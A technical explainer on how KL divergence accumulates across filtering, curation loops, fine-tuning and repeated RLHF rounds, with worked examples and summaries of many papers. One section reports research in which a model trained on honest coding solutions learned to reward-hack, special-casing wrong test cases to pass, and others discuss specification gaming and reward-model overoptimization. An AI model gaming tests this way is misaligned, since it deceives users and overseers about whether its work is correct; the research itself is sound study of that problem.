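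A weak correlation between rewards matters more as the number of stages grows, because every pair of stages adds to the total beyond the sum of the individual stages. Ten stages of 1 nat each total 10 nats if their rewards are uncorrelated, but 19 nats if each pair of rewards has a correlation of 0.1. If all ten stages shared one reward, they would total 100 nats.

Real rewards are rarely Gaussian, but the formula is still approximately right for small tilts, because the KL divergence of a small tilt is about half the variance of r/β whatever the distribution. It can be badly wrong for large tilts. Two rewards that are uncorrelated among ordinary outputs may also rise together among extreme ones, for example if the same trick earns undeservedly high scores from both reward models. A correlation measured on ordinary outputs would not show this.

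### Where the growth stops

A Gaussian reward has no maximum, so repeated tilting can move the distribution arbitrarily far from P0. With a bounded reward, the shift is limited by how probable the highest-scoring outputs were under P0. Let s be the total exponent after all the stages, s_max its highest value, and p* the probability under P0 of the outputs that reach it. The normalizing constant is at least p*·exp(s_max), so the density ratio to P0, which is exp(s) divided by that constant, is at most 1/p*. The total KL divergence and the maximum log ratio are therefore both at most ln(1/p*).

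Suppose that 5% of human repairs for a difficult bug pass its tests, and that the company tunes repeatedly with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, at β = 0.5. However many times it tunes, the KL divergence from the distribution of human repairs cannot exceed ln 20, or 3.00 nats.

| Rounds | Share of repairs that pass | Sum of the rounds' own KL (nats) | KL from the start (nats) | Prediction of the k² rule (nats) |
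|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 74.2% | 0.74 | 1.66 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 95.5% | 0.90 | 2.68 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 0.93 | 2.94 | 4.52 |

The second round increases the total almost sixfold, more than the k² rule predicts, because a reward that few outputs earn is far from Gaussian. After that, both the total and the sum of the rounds level off, but the sum stays below a third of the true total.

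For a pass-or-fail reward, the ceiling is the KL divergence of a filter that keeps only the passes, so tuning on that reward can't move the model further than the filter would. But a learned reward model gives almost every text its own score, so a single text may score highest. If that text has a starting probability of 10⁻³⁹, the ceiling is about 90 nats, which is too high to be useful in practice.

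### Filtering as reinforcement learning in disguise

Tilts can also arise without reinforcement learning. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains these enlarged pictures, and later models may train on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when this loop repeats.

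In their model of the loop, each round starts by drawing K candidates from the current distribution p_t. A person with reward function r picks candidate x_i with probability

exp(r(x_i)) / [exp(r(x_1)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

which favors better candidates but doesn't guarantee that the best one wins. The next model trains to imitate the picks and, in the ideal case, reproduces their distribution exactly. It never sees a reward or a rejected candidate.

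The probability of an output x therefore changes by K times its average chance of being picked from a group that includes it. This factor can't exceed K, the same cap as for best-of-K. As K grows, the sum in the denominator, divided by K, settles down to the average of exp(r) over the current distribution (by the law of large numbers), and the update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) under p_t)

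This is an exponential tilt with β = 1. Since inverse penalties add, t rounds are equivalent to KL-regularized reinforcement learning from the original model with β = 1/t. Nobody chose this penalty, and it weakens with each round.

Suppose people shown one short patch and one long patch choose the short one nine times in ten, and the model starts with equal numbers of each. One round of curation raises the share of short patches to 70% with K = 2 candidates, 83% with K = 4, and 90% in the limit. Adding candidates brings the result closer to a fixed tilt, whereas in best-of-n it keeps strengthening the selection.

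Ferbach and colleagues also work out where the loop ends, for any K of at least 2. They prove that each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

((K−1)/K) · (variance of exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the original model can reach. The average can never exceed exp(r*), so the gains must have a finite sum. The variance must therefore shrink to zero, and the average must approach its maximum. If the original model gives the top-scoring outputs some positive probability, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs and rescaled. This is exactly what a hard filter for the top reward would produce, with a KL divergence equal to the ceiling ln(1/p*).

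Mixing in real data can keep the departure bounded. Suppose each round trains on one part reference data to λ parts curated samples. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if λ < 1/(K−1), then after any number of rounds

KL(p_t‖p_ref) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K−1))

The proof bounds the density ratio, which is a stronger result. If no output is more than M times as likely as in the reference data, the next round's ratio is at most (1 + λKM)/(1 + λ), which stays at or below M when M = 1/(1 − λ(K−1)). With K = 4 and one part curated data to four parts real data, no output is ever more than 4 times as likely as in the reference data, and the KL divergence never exceeds 1.39 nats.

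The condition on λ is demanding because it requires the curated share of the training data to be below 1/K. The guarantee therefore disappears in the limit of many candidates, where curation becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning. Above that share, real data still keeps each ordinary output at no less than 1/(1+λ) of its reference probability, but a rare output that wins nearly all its comparisons can become more probable with each round.

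Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, partly fill this gap. They allow for raters who differ from one another and choose inconsistently, and prove that the loop still converges to a fixed point if it includes reference data and an unlimited number of candidates. That makes the loop predictable, although the fixed point could be far from human behavior.

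Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on simple two-dimensional data and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, using a classifier's outputs as the reward. When they rewarded the probability that an image showed an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. Rewarding the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted also made the class proportions increasingly unequal. When a third of the training data was curated and the rest was real, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose and then leveled off. The theorem covers that share only for K = 2, so the loop may be more stable in practice than the theorem guarantees.

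### Curation by people who disagree

Ferbach and colleagues assume a single reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study what happens when each pick follows r1 with probability q and r2 otherwise. With many candidates, the update multiplies the probability of each output by

q · exp(r1(x))/Z1 + (1−q) · exp(r2(x))/Z2

where Z1 and Z2 are the current averages of exp(r1) and exp(r2). This adds two tilts together, whereas consecutive stages multiply them, and the difference can decide which outputs survive.

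Suppose the assistant initially chooses equally often among three repairs. One scores 5 for speed and 0 for readability, another scores 0 and 5, and a compromise scores 3 on both. Tuning for speed and then for readability, with β = 1 each time, gives the compromise 58% of the probability, because it has the highest total score. If half of the picks are instead weighted by speed and half by readability, the compromise falls from one third to 12% after one round and 3% after two, and the other two repairs share the rest.

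Falahati and colleagues prove that neither preference takes over if outputs outside the two near-optimal regions lose probability every round and each preference gives clearly lower scores to outputs in the other's region. The share of outputs in r1's region then ends up close to q. If q is 0.5 and each preference boosts outputs in the other's region at most 5% as much as those in its own, the share settles between 47% and 53%.

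This preserves variety, but it doesn't keep the model close to its starting distribution, because all the probability moves into the two favored regions. If those regions together held 1% of the original probability, the final KL divergence is at least ln 100, or about 4.61 nats.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory when the preferences have equal weight. Falahati and colleagues rewarded different classes and measured the KL divergence of the resulting class distribution from a uniform one, which is roughly its divergence from the original data. After 25 rounds, the divergence was 2.27 nats with one preference (the maximum is ln 10 ≈ 2.30), 1.20 with two and 0.62 with five.

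Unequal weights worked less well. With q = 0.3 the divergence was again 2.27 nats, whereas a 30–70 split between two classes would give 1.69. The minority preference had almost no influence, perhaps because real training only approximates the updates in the proof.

The researchers also retrained a language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for 30 rounds on its own curated outputs. Selecting only for helpfulness or only for safety made the model worse on the other criterion. Using each criterion half the time kept the model competitive on both, and its text was less repetitive. In a separate simulation, results with 256 or more candidates per pick were almost indistinguishable from the theoretical limit, while 16 or 32 candidates gave slower change.

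### Curating a training corpus repeatedly

The same mathematics applies to filtering existing documents. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes training a model on a corpus, having it score every document against written principles, discarding those it rates as harmful, and repeating this with a new model trained on what remains. A second pass can remove more documents, even with the same threshold, because a different model is scoring them. Since the process never adds documents, it must eventually stop removing them. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, a fraction (1−p)ⁿ of the original harmful documents is left after n rounds.

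These are nested hard filters, so their departures add exactly, and the total depends only on how much of the corpus survives. If all the rounds together discard 5% of the documents, the corpus has moved only 0.05 nats. (The behavior of the resulting model could change by more or less than this.)

Young also suggests a variant that multiplies each document's weight by the share of pairwise comparisons it wins. If the documents it is compared with are drawn from the current weighted corpus, this is exactly Ferbach and colleagues' update with K = 2. Young expects this variant to be gentler than deletion, because a chemistry text with both good and bad uses could stay in the corpus at a low weight.

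This is true of a single round, but over many rounds the variant may well be harsher than the filter. A document that wins 40% of its comparisons keeps about 80% of its weight after one round and, if its win rate stays the same, about 11% after ten. If the judge's preferences stay fixed, the reweighting continues until only the top-rated documents have any weight, whereas the filter stops once every remaining document is acceptable.

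Young reports no experiments and says the main results assume that the filter doesn't get worse from round to round. The filter might get worse if a model needs to have seen harmful text to recognize it.

Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, tested repeated filtering for its effect on general performance, not safety. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on about 11.5 million pairs from the web. They used each model to select the 30% of pairs it rated as the best matches, then trained a new model from scratch on those. The four successive models had average scores of 13.5, 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6, so each gain was smaller than the last. A single model scored 18.4 when trained on all the data for as long as the four combined.

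Each round in this experiment selected 30% of the pairs from the full dataset, so the training data was always ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats from the original. Three nested filters of the same strength would have kept 2.7% of the pairs, which is 3.61 nats from the original.

The method that Nicolicioiu and colleagues recommend is milder still, because it keeps the whole dataset and doubles the weight of the selected pairs. This shifts the data distribution by only 0.06 nats. In longer runs with OpenAI's CLIP model as the judge, training on the selected pairs alone scored 17.3, compared with 19.0 for all the data and 19.6 for the reweighted mix. The difference between the last two scores is smaller than the variation between runs.

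## Filtered demonstrations as the first stage

The figures of 1.20 and 0.06 nats in the image-caption experiments measure how far the training data departs from human behavior. The next stage of a pipeline starts from a model trained on such data, and that model can be closer to human behavior than the data, or much further away.

Engineers' logs often contain neither distance. When the software company begins reinforcement learning, its reference policy is the model it trained on filtered repairs, so the KL divergence on the engineers' chart starts at zero. If the company kept the top quarter of its records and the model copied them exactly, the model is already 1.39 nats from human programmers at that point, and a chart that ends at 2 nats means a total of 3.39. No chart tracks the filter, which may be a short script that someone ran before training. If the company deleted the rejected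 records without counting them, it can no longer work out the acceptance rate.

Sometimes developers never had access to the original distribution. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of mathematical reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Other researchers had selected these examples from about 59,000 candidates. Qin and Springenberg's method needs a reference distribution, but they had neither Gemini's weights nor its training data, so they used Qwen itself. Keeping one example in 59 is a departure of about 4.08 nats from the candidate pool, and a distance measured from Qwen doesn't include it.

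### The filtered data and the trained model

The dataset departure is the KL divergence of the filtered records from the full set, which is ln(1/a) if the acceptance rate is a. The model departure is KL(P1‖P0), where P1 is the trained model. The two can differ even if the model learns perfectly, because the dataset contains both tasks and solutions, and the model learns only the solutions.

Suppose half of the company's bugs are easy and half are hard, and human repairs pass the tests 95% of the time on easy bugs and 5% of the time on hard ones. The filter accepts half of all records, so the dataset departure is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A perfect learner departs from human programmers by 0.05 nats on an easy bug and by ln 20, or 3.00 nats, on a hard one. If customers send equal numbers of each, the model departure averages 1.52 nats. The cap on the density ratio for hard bugs is 20 instead of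 2. Departures after a hard cut still add exactly, but only when they are computed separately for each bug, using that bug's acceptance rate.

The dataset figure can also be too high. In *MetaCurate*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) collected 4,286 attempts by the model DeepSeek V4 Pro to fix 1,415 software issues, usually three attempts per issue. Of these attempts, 41% passed the tests, so keeping only those gives a dataset departure of 0.89 nats. But on 90% of the issues, the attempts either all passed or all failed. Choosing between attempts at the same issue therefore accounts for at most about 0.1 of the 0.89 nats. The rest comes from dropping issues that DeepSeek V4 Pro never solved. On issues like those, the trained model has no examples to copy, so its behavior depends on how it generalizes.

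### Imperfect copies

A trained model may not fully match the filtered distribution. Suppose a quarter of human repairs pass and 90% of the model's repairs pass, with the proportions among passing repairs and among failing repairs unchanged. The model's departure from the human distribution is 0.95 nats, less than the filter's 1.39. If the company then runs the same tests at inference and discards failures, that step has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. The two stages sum to 1.06 nats, but the total departure is 1.39 because the final distribution is the same as the filtered one. Underfitting therefore makes the first stage look smaller without reducing the total if a later stage selects for the same thing.

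Giving probability to outputs that no demonstrator would produce is a more serious error. As the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* explains, supervised fine-tuning minimizes the KL divergence averaged over the data. This heavily penalizes a model for missing something the demonstrators did, but barely penalizes it for adding something they didn't do. If a model copies the filtered repairs perfectly 99% of the time and writes the same bizarre text the other 1%, its training loss is only 0.01 nats higher than that of a perfect copy.

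The model departure, which averages over the model's own outputs, rises much more. If a human would write that text with probability 10⁻³⁹, the departure is 2.21 nats instead of 1.39. A 10% quantilizer that happens to score the text highly would then raise its share from 1% to 10%, bringing the total to 12.1 nats, compared with 3.7 from the formula for an ideal filter followed by an ideal quantilizer. If no human would ever write the text, the KL divergence is infinite and the density ratio has no upper bound. Qin and Springenberg exclude this case in their theory by assuming that the model can produce only what the reference policy can.

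### Curated fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg argue that training on filtered data is already a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for records that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. The argument starts from the trained model's pass rate, which equals the average over reference outputs of the density ratio p/π_ref times the reward. Since any positive number x is at least 1 + ln x,

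pass rate ≥ a · (1 + average of ln(p/π_ref) over the accepted records)

Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted records maximizes the right-hand side. The two sides are equal at the start, when the model equals the reference, and separate as the model moves away from it. With a = 0.25, a model that perfectly reproduces the filtered data distribution has a pass rate of 1, but the right-hand side is 0.60.

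So a company that keeps only the repairs that pass their tests, and then tunes its model to pass tests, has optimized the same reward twice, although its reinforcement learning logs record only the second optimization.

An example from the paper shows how much the size of the first stage depends on the training method. An agent chooses between two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right lever always pays out, and the demonstrators choose each equally often. A filter that keeps only records with a payout accepts three quarters of them, a dataset departure of 0.29 nats. Right pulls make up two thirds of the remaining records, so a model trained to imitate them pulls right two thirds of the time and gets a payout 5/6 of the time. Its departure from the demonstrators is only 0.06 nats. The other 0.23 nats come from luck, because the filter kept the left pulls that happened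 to pay out, but the left lever still pays out only half the time when the model pulls it.

Qin and Springenberg also propose a variant that weights each accepted record by how much more likely it is under a recent copy of the model than under the reference. In the lever example, each update then favors the right lever more strongly, and the agent ends up always pulling it. This is the best policy, with a departure of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training on the same filtered records can therefore produce a model departure far below the dataset departure or more than twice as large. With many possible outputs, the weights can grow without limit, so the method clips or smooths them.

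Trained on the 1,000 mathematics examples, the weighted variant scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. The advantage was smaller in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), where models trained on filtered answers averaged 31.9% across five mathematics benchmarks with the weighted variant and 30.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

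### Equal success at different distances

If a model always passes the test, then whatever else it does,

KL(P1‖P0) = ln(1/a) + KL(P1‖F)

where F is P0 restricted to passing outputs. The last term is never negative, so ln(1/a) is the smallest departure at which a model can always succeed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this and examine how far different training methods exceed the minimum. Their distances start from the model before tuning, not from human behavior.

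In experiments published at ICLR 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward for success and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested each one on unrelated tasks to measure what it had forgotten.

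At the same level of success on the new task, the fine-tuned models had forgotten much more, especially in mathematics, than the models trained by reinforcement learning, which had lost almost nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues had filtered the mathematics demonstrations by sampling up to 16 answers per question from another model, DeepSeek R1, and keeping one that was correct. This removed the wrong answers, but the remaining ones were still in R1's style, and imitating them made Qwen's answers more like R1's.

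A smaller experiment allowed hundreds of training runs per method. A simple network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, odd or even. Suppose that when the original network sees an even digit, it names an even digit 90% of the time, choosing equally among the five. Removing its wrong answers moves it 0.11 nats from the original. Training it to answer 0 for every even digit makes it just as accurate but moves it 1.71 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues used fixed labels like this in one of their fine-tuning runs, and the network forgot more of a second task, classifying pictures of clothing, than it did under reinforcement learning.

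Lambert's book cites an R² of 0.96 between KL divergence and forgetting, which comes from this experiment. The same curve fitted the networks regardless of training method. The 0.96 figure uses KL divergence averaged over the original network's outputs, and averaging over the new network's outputs instead gave 0.93. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisier measurements. The choice of average matters for filters, because a perfect filter gives some of the original network's outputs zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite when averaged over the original's outputs. Real networks never assign exactly zero probability, so the measured values stay finite.

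Reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from training on the model's own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled answers from the current model and fine-tuned it only on the correct ones, which is repeated filtering without any penalty for mistakes. The resulting model stayed about as close to the original as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the digit network on the correct labels closest to its original behavior, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

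So if the software company trains a model on its own filtered repairs, the model will probably stay close to its earlier self, but not necessarily to human programmers. Training on human demonstrations may move a pretrained model far from where it started and closer to P0.

### Correct answers that teach the wrong habit

A filter checks only some features of a record, but the model learns from all of it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) show how far a trained model's behavior can differ from what the filter selected for. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong. An honest solution fails that test, and a program can pass it only by special-casing that input, which the researchers counted as a hack.

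They first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then drew ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks using another language model and manual checks. This left 146 honest examples. Finally, they trained the model on these examples with the instruction to hack removed.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in during training, hacking fell. The likely cause of the increase is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. This reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, included an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. The model had learned to think about passing tests without being asked to, and this led to more hacks on new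 problems.

If every problem had the same 28% hack rate, the filter moved the data only 0.33 nats from what the model wrote under the instruction. Removing the instruction added a further shift that the acceptance rate doesn't capture, since the model would rarely have reasoned this way without it. A model that copied the filtered data perfectly would never hack, and no later stage could bring hacks back. The trained model instead hacked more, even though the filter had removed the hacks from its training data, so later tuning on test results would have more hacks to reinforce.

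Training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* covers only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and says the mechanism is unlikely to explain reward hacking in today's leading models. It also doesn't include training on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested its explanation more directly.

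*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes generating outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then training on them as if the prompt had allowed it. In one test, the researchers took the best of 50 outputs from GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by a metric that was easy to game, and fine-tuned the model on the selected outputs. The paper reports that this normally taught the model to game its instructions, but that swapping the prompts prevented it.

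### Filters found by search

Kim and colleagues built their filter by automated search. The filter combines rules written in code, a rubric that a language model applies, and a formula that turns the results into a score. GPT-5.6 Luna first judged which attempt in each of 5,674 pairs would make the better training example. Then, in each of 12 rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proposed three revisions to the filter, and the search adopted a revision only if its scores agreed with Luna's judgments clearly better than the previous version's did.

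The final filter selected the top 1,000 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 4,286 attempts. Qwen 3.5 9B solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, before training on any attempts, and 64.0% after training on the selected 1,000. It solved 61.7% after training on a random 1,000 instead, and 61.9% after training on 1,000 that had passed their tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating DeepSeek V4 Pro, even on randomly chosen attempts, and the final filter's choice of examples added about two points.

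Selecting the top 1,000 is quantilization with q = 0.23, so the dataset departure is 1.46 nats and the cap on the density ratio is 4.29. Both numbers would be the same if a programmer had written the filter without any search. A random 1,000 would have zero departure, apart from sampling error, because random choice doesn't favor any kind of attempt.

The search instead affects which attempts get the boost. Suppose 5% of the attempts contain a subtle flaw that the judge scores highly. A filter unrelated to the flaw leaves its share at 5%. A filter optimized to agree with the judge could raise the share to 21%, the most the cap allows. If the company later ranked the trained model's outputs with the same judge, a 10% quantilizer could then return only flawed repairs.

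Kim and colleagues checked whether the search had overfitted to the pairs it used. Between the third round and the end, the filter's agreement with the judge rose from 0.845 to 0.912 on those pairs and from 0.830 to 0.896 on attempts the search had never used. This is good evidence that it hadn't, but the check can't detect mistakes the judge makes consistently. Other models might not reveal them either, since the four they compared agreed on 90% to 96% of the pairs on which each gave a consistent answer.

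When one attempt had passed the tests and the other had failed, the judge also preferred the failed one 28.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that a failed attempt can contain a sound diagnosis, so some of these preferences may be right. SWE-bench scores, which don't depend on the judge, rose from 62.4% to 64.0% over the same rounds. But SWE-bench also scores repairs by running tests, so it would miss any flaw that the tests don't catch.

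## Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning with a moving reference

Every score, whether from a test suite or a reward model, is wrong for some outputs, and a long run of reinforcement learning tends to exploit those errors. Developers who rely on human feedback therefore often work in rounds. They tune the model, collect human judgments of its new outputs, train a new reward model on them, and tune again. In each round, they can keep the original model as the reference for measuring how far the tuned model has moved, or replace it with the latest model.

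### A prediction about refreshed reward models

Gao and colleagues made a prediction about such rounds in 2022, based on measurements of single rounds. In their experiments, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used the results to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score R rose and then fell along these curves:

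best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − b·ln d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains. Each method has its own fitted values. (Gao and colleagues write β for b, but β already stands for the KL penalty here.) Larger proxies had a smaller b. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

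Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. This matches the √K rule for stages that share one reward. Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't improve it at any given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

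To extend the formula to k rounds, they assumed that α and b stay the same each time the reward model is refreshed, and that the distances d add. If each round covers a distance of d/k, the rounds together gain

k · (d/k)(α − b·ln(d/k)) = d(α − b·ln d) + b·d·ln k

The last term, b·d·ln k, is the benefit of splitting the same total distance into k rounds.

With the invented values α = 1 and b = 0.3, one round that goes to d = 10, a KL divergence of 100 nats, gives a gold score of 3.09. Four rounds of d = 2.5 add 1.81 each, for a total of 7.25. Each of these rounds ends 6.25 nats from its own starting point. These divergences sum to 25 nats, although the final model is 100 nats from the first.

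Under the formula, a later round gains as much as an earlier one, so the best plan would be to run every round to its own peak. With these values, a single round peaks at a score of 3.09, at a KL divergence of 106 nats. Four such rounds would score 12.4 at about 1,700 nats. In general, k rounds would reach k times the best single-round score at k² times the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption and left multi-round training to future work. They expected the formula to fail if the rounds are too short. They also noted that fresh reward models don't help with the part of the error that α captures, such as ordinary noise in the proxy's scores.

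Their evidence that distances add came from single runs against one reward model. A refreshed reward model has different errors, so consecutive rounds may push the policy in slightly different directions. In the Gaussian case, two rounds of d = 5 whose rewards have a correlation of 0.8 reach d = 9.5 instead of 10. Assuming that distances add is therefore a fairly harmless error, because the policy reaches the same gold score with less total departure. The assumption of constant coefficients matters more. If b rises because each new reward model must score stranger outputs, the predicted gain could disappear.

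### Four rounds in an experiment

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the reward model that supplied the gold labels had 7 billion. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a proxy, and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very small penalty (β = 0.0001).

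They compared three ways to start a round: restarting the policy from the supervised model, continuing from the end of the previous round, or starting from a weighted average of the previous round's first and last weights. In the last two, the KL reference moved with the starting point.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust method, especially with a reward model trained on all the preferences collected so far. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained at the end.

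The policies that didn't restart began each round far from the supervised model. Those that continued from the previous policy overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy: the policy's outputs had become too uniform. A better reward model can presumably do little if the policy rarely produces anything better to reward. Averaging the weights worked more steadily, particularly with the larger reward model, but it didn't fix the runs that had overoptimized badly.

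These results are only weak evidence on whether distances add. When every round restarts from the supervised model, there are no distances to add. Policies that don't restart there accumulate distance, but testing the √KL rule would require measuring the distance at the end of each round from both the round's starting policy and the supervised model. Wolf and colleagues instead compare gold scores at a given KL divergence from the supervised model.

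The coefficients did not stay constant in the experiment. The curve of gold score against KL divergence could get worse from round to round without restarts, but it improved with them, partly because the best method's reward model had four times as much data by the end.

Gao and colleagues' formula also describes a gentler procedure that splits a fixed distance into short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues' first round went well past the peak in gold score. Policies that stopped before their gold scores fell might have continued safely into later rounds, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart from the supervised model.

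### Moving the reference up to the policy

A reference reset keeps the current policy and makes a copy of it the new reference, whereas restarting returns the policy to an earlier model. The measured KL divergence drops to zero at the reset, then grows again as training continues.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes using resets to prolong the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The team trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, so the policy barely changed. At other times progress stalled and the KL divergence spiked. When the team simply extended the first run, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply.

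One possible reason such a small penalty could dominate is the way the team estimated KL divergence. Their estimator adds x − ln x − 1 for each sample, where x is the sample's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. A sample that is 1,000 times more likely under the reference adds 992, although its log ratio is only 6.9, so a few such samples could produce a spike.

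To fix this, the team reset the reference and the optimizer's internal state, then continued training. Over eight successive runs, the model gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The gain on logic puzzles is partly due to formatting, because the original model often put correct answers in the wrong tags.

How much of this came from the resets is hard to tell, because later runs also changed the training data, the reward, the number of samples per problem or the length of text the model could write. The second run is the cleanest comparison, since it used the same setup as the first. Validation scores kept improving after that reset, but the fresh optimizer state could have caused the improvement.

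In the ideal case, a team shouldn't need to reset the reference. By the β/k rule for converged rounds, it could keep the original reference and lower the penalty from β to β/k.

In the Reddit experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, resets did better than a carefully tuned fixed penalty for three of the four models, often by a wide margin. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against human-written summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with the fixed penalty. The fourth model's win rate was slightly lower with resets, at 82.0% compared with 82.5%.

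Measurements during training help to explain the difference. After each reset, the gradients spiked and the reward climbed quickly. The gradients shrank only after the reward had leveled off, and the reward model then became more accurate on the policy's outputs. The researchers therefore scheduled resets to leave time for this, rather than resetting as soon as progress stalled.

The advantage did not carry over to a broader set of instructions. Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the AlpacaFarm dataset and had GPT-4.1-nano judge the results:

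| Method | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets beat the fixed penalty only for the smallest model, and by half a point. Penalizing large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, did better than either. If resets help because they lead to flatter regions, a developer may be able to get that benefit without moving the reference.

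### Keeping the best answers within reach

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for resets. It defines a model's coverage as the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal answer, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. A model that answers each prompt optimally one time in six has a coverage of 6, and best-of-n can find optimal answers from it with a modest number of samples.

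Reinforcement learning can do much worse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem where the model starts with a coverage of at most 6, and standard policy-gradient training makes the optimal answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. This happens even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent it.

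Training can make the best answer less likely even as the average reward rises. Suppose the software company's assistant writes an excellent repair 10% of the time (reward 1), an adequate one 60% of the time (reward 0.9) and a failing one 30% of the time (reward 0). The average reward is 0.64. In the simplest version of the policy gradient, each answer has an adjustable log weight, which changes by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The changes are 0.036 for the excellent repair, 0.156 for the adequate one and −0.192 for the failing one. After one step of this size, the average reward is 0.70, but the excellent repair has fallen from 10% to 9.8%. The adequate repair's log weight rose more because that repair was already more common.

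An exact tilt can't do this, because it multiplies the probability of the highest-reward answers by the largest factor. With β = 1, it would raise the probability of the excellent repair to 13.3%. A strong penalty keeps each round's target close to its reference, which makes the target easier to reach accurately but leaves the model close to where it started. Resetting the reference lets these small improvements accumulate. After t exact rounds, the average reward is within β·ln(C)/t of the maximum, where C is the starting model's coverage.

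Real rounds are never exact, so the main theorem allows a small error in each. Over ten rounds with a starting coverage of 6, each round must end within about 0.000008 nats of its ideal tilt. The theorem then guarantees that, for at least 72% of prompts, optimal answers never fall below half their original probability. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The full convergence results also assume a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features, and a reward linear in those features.

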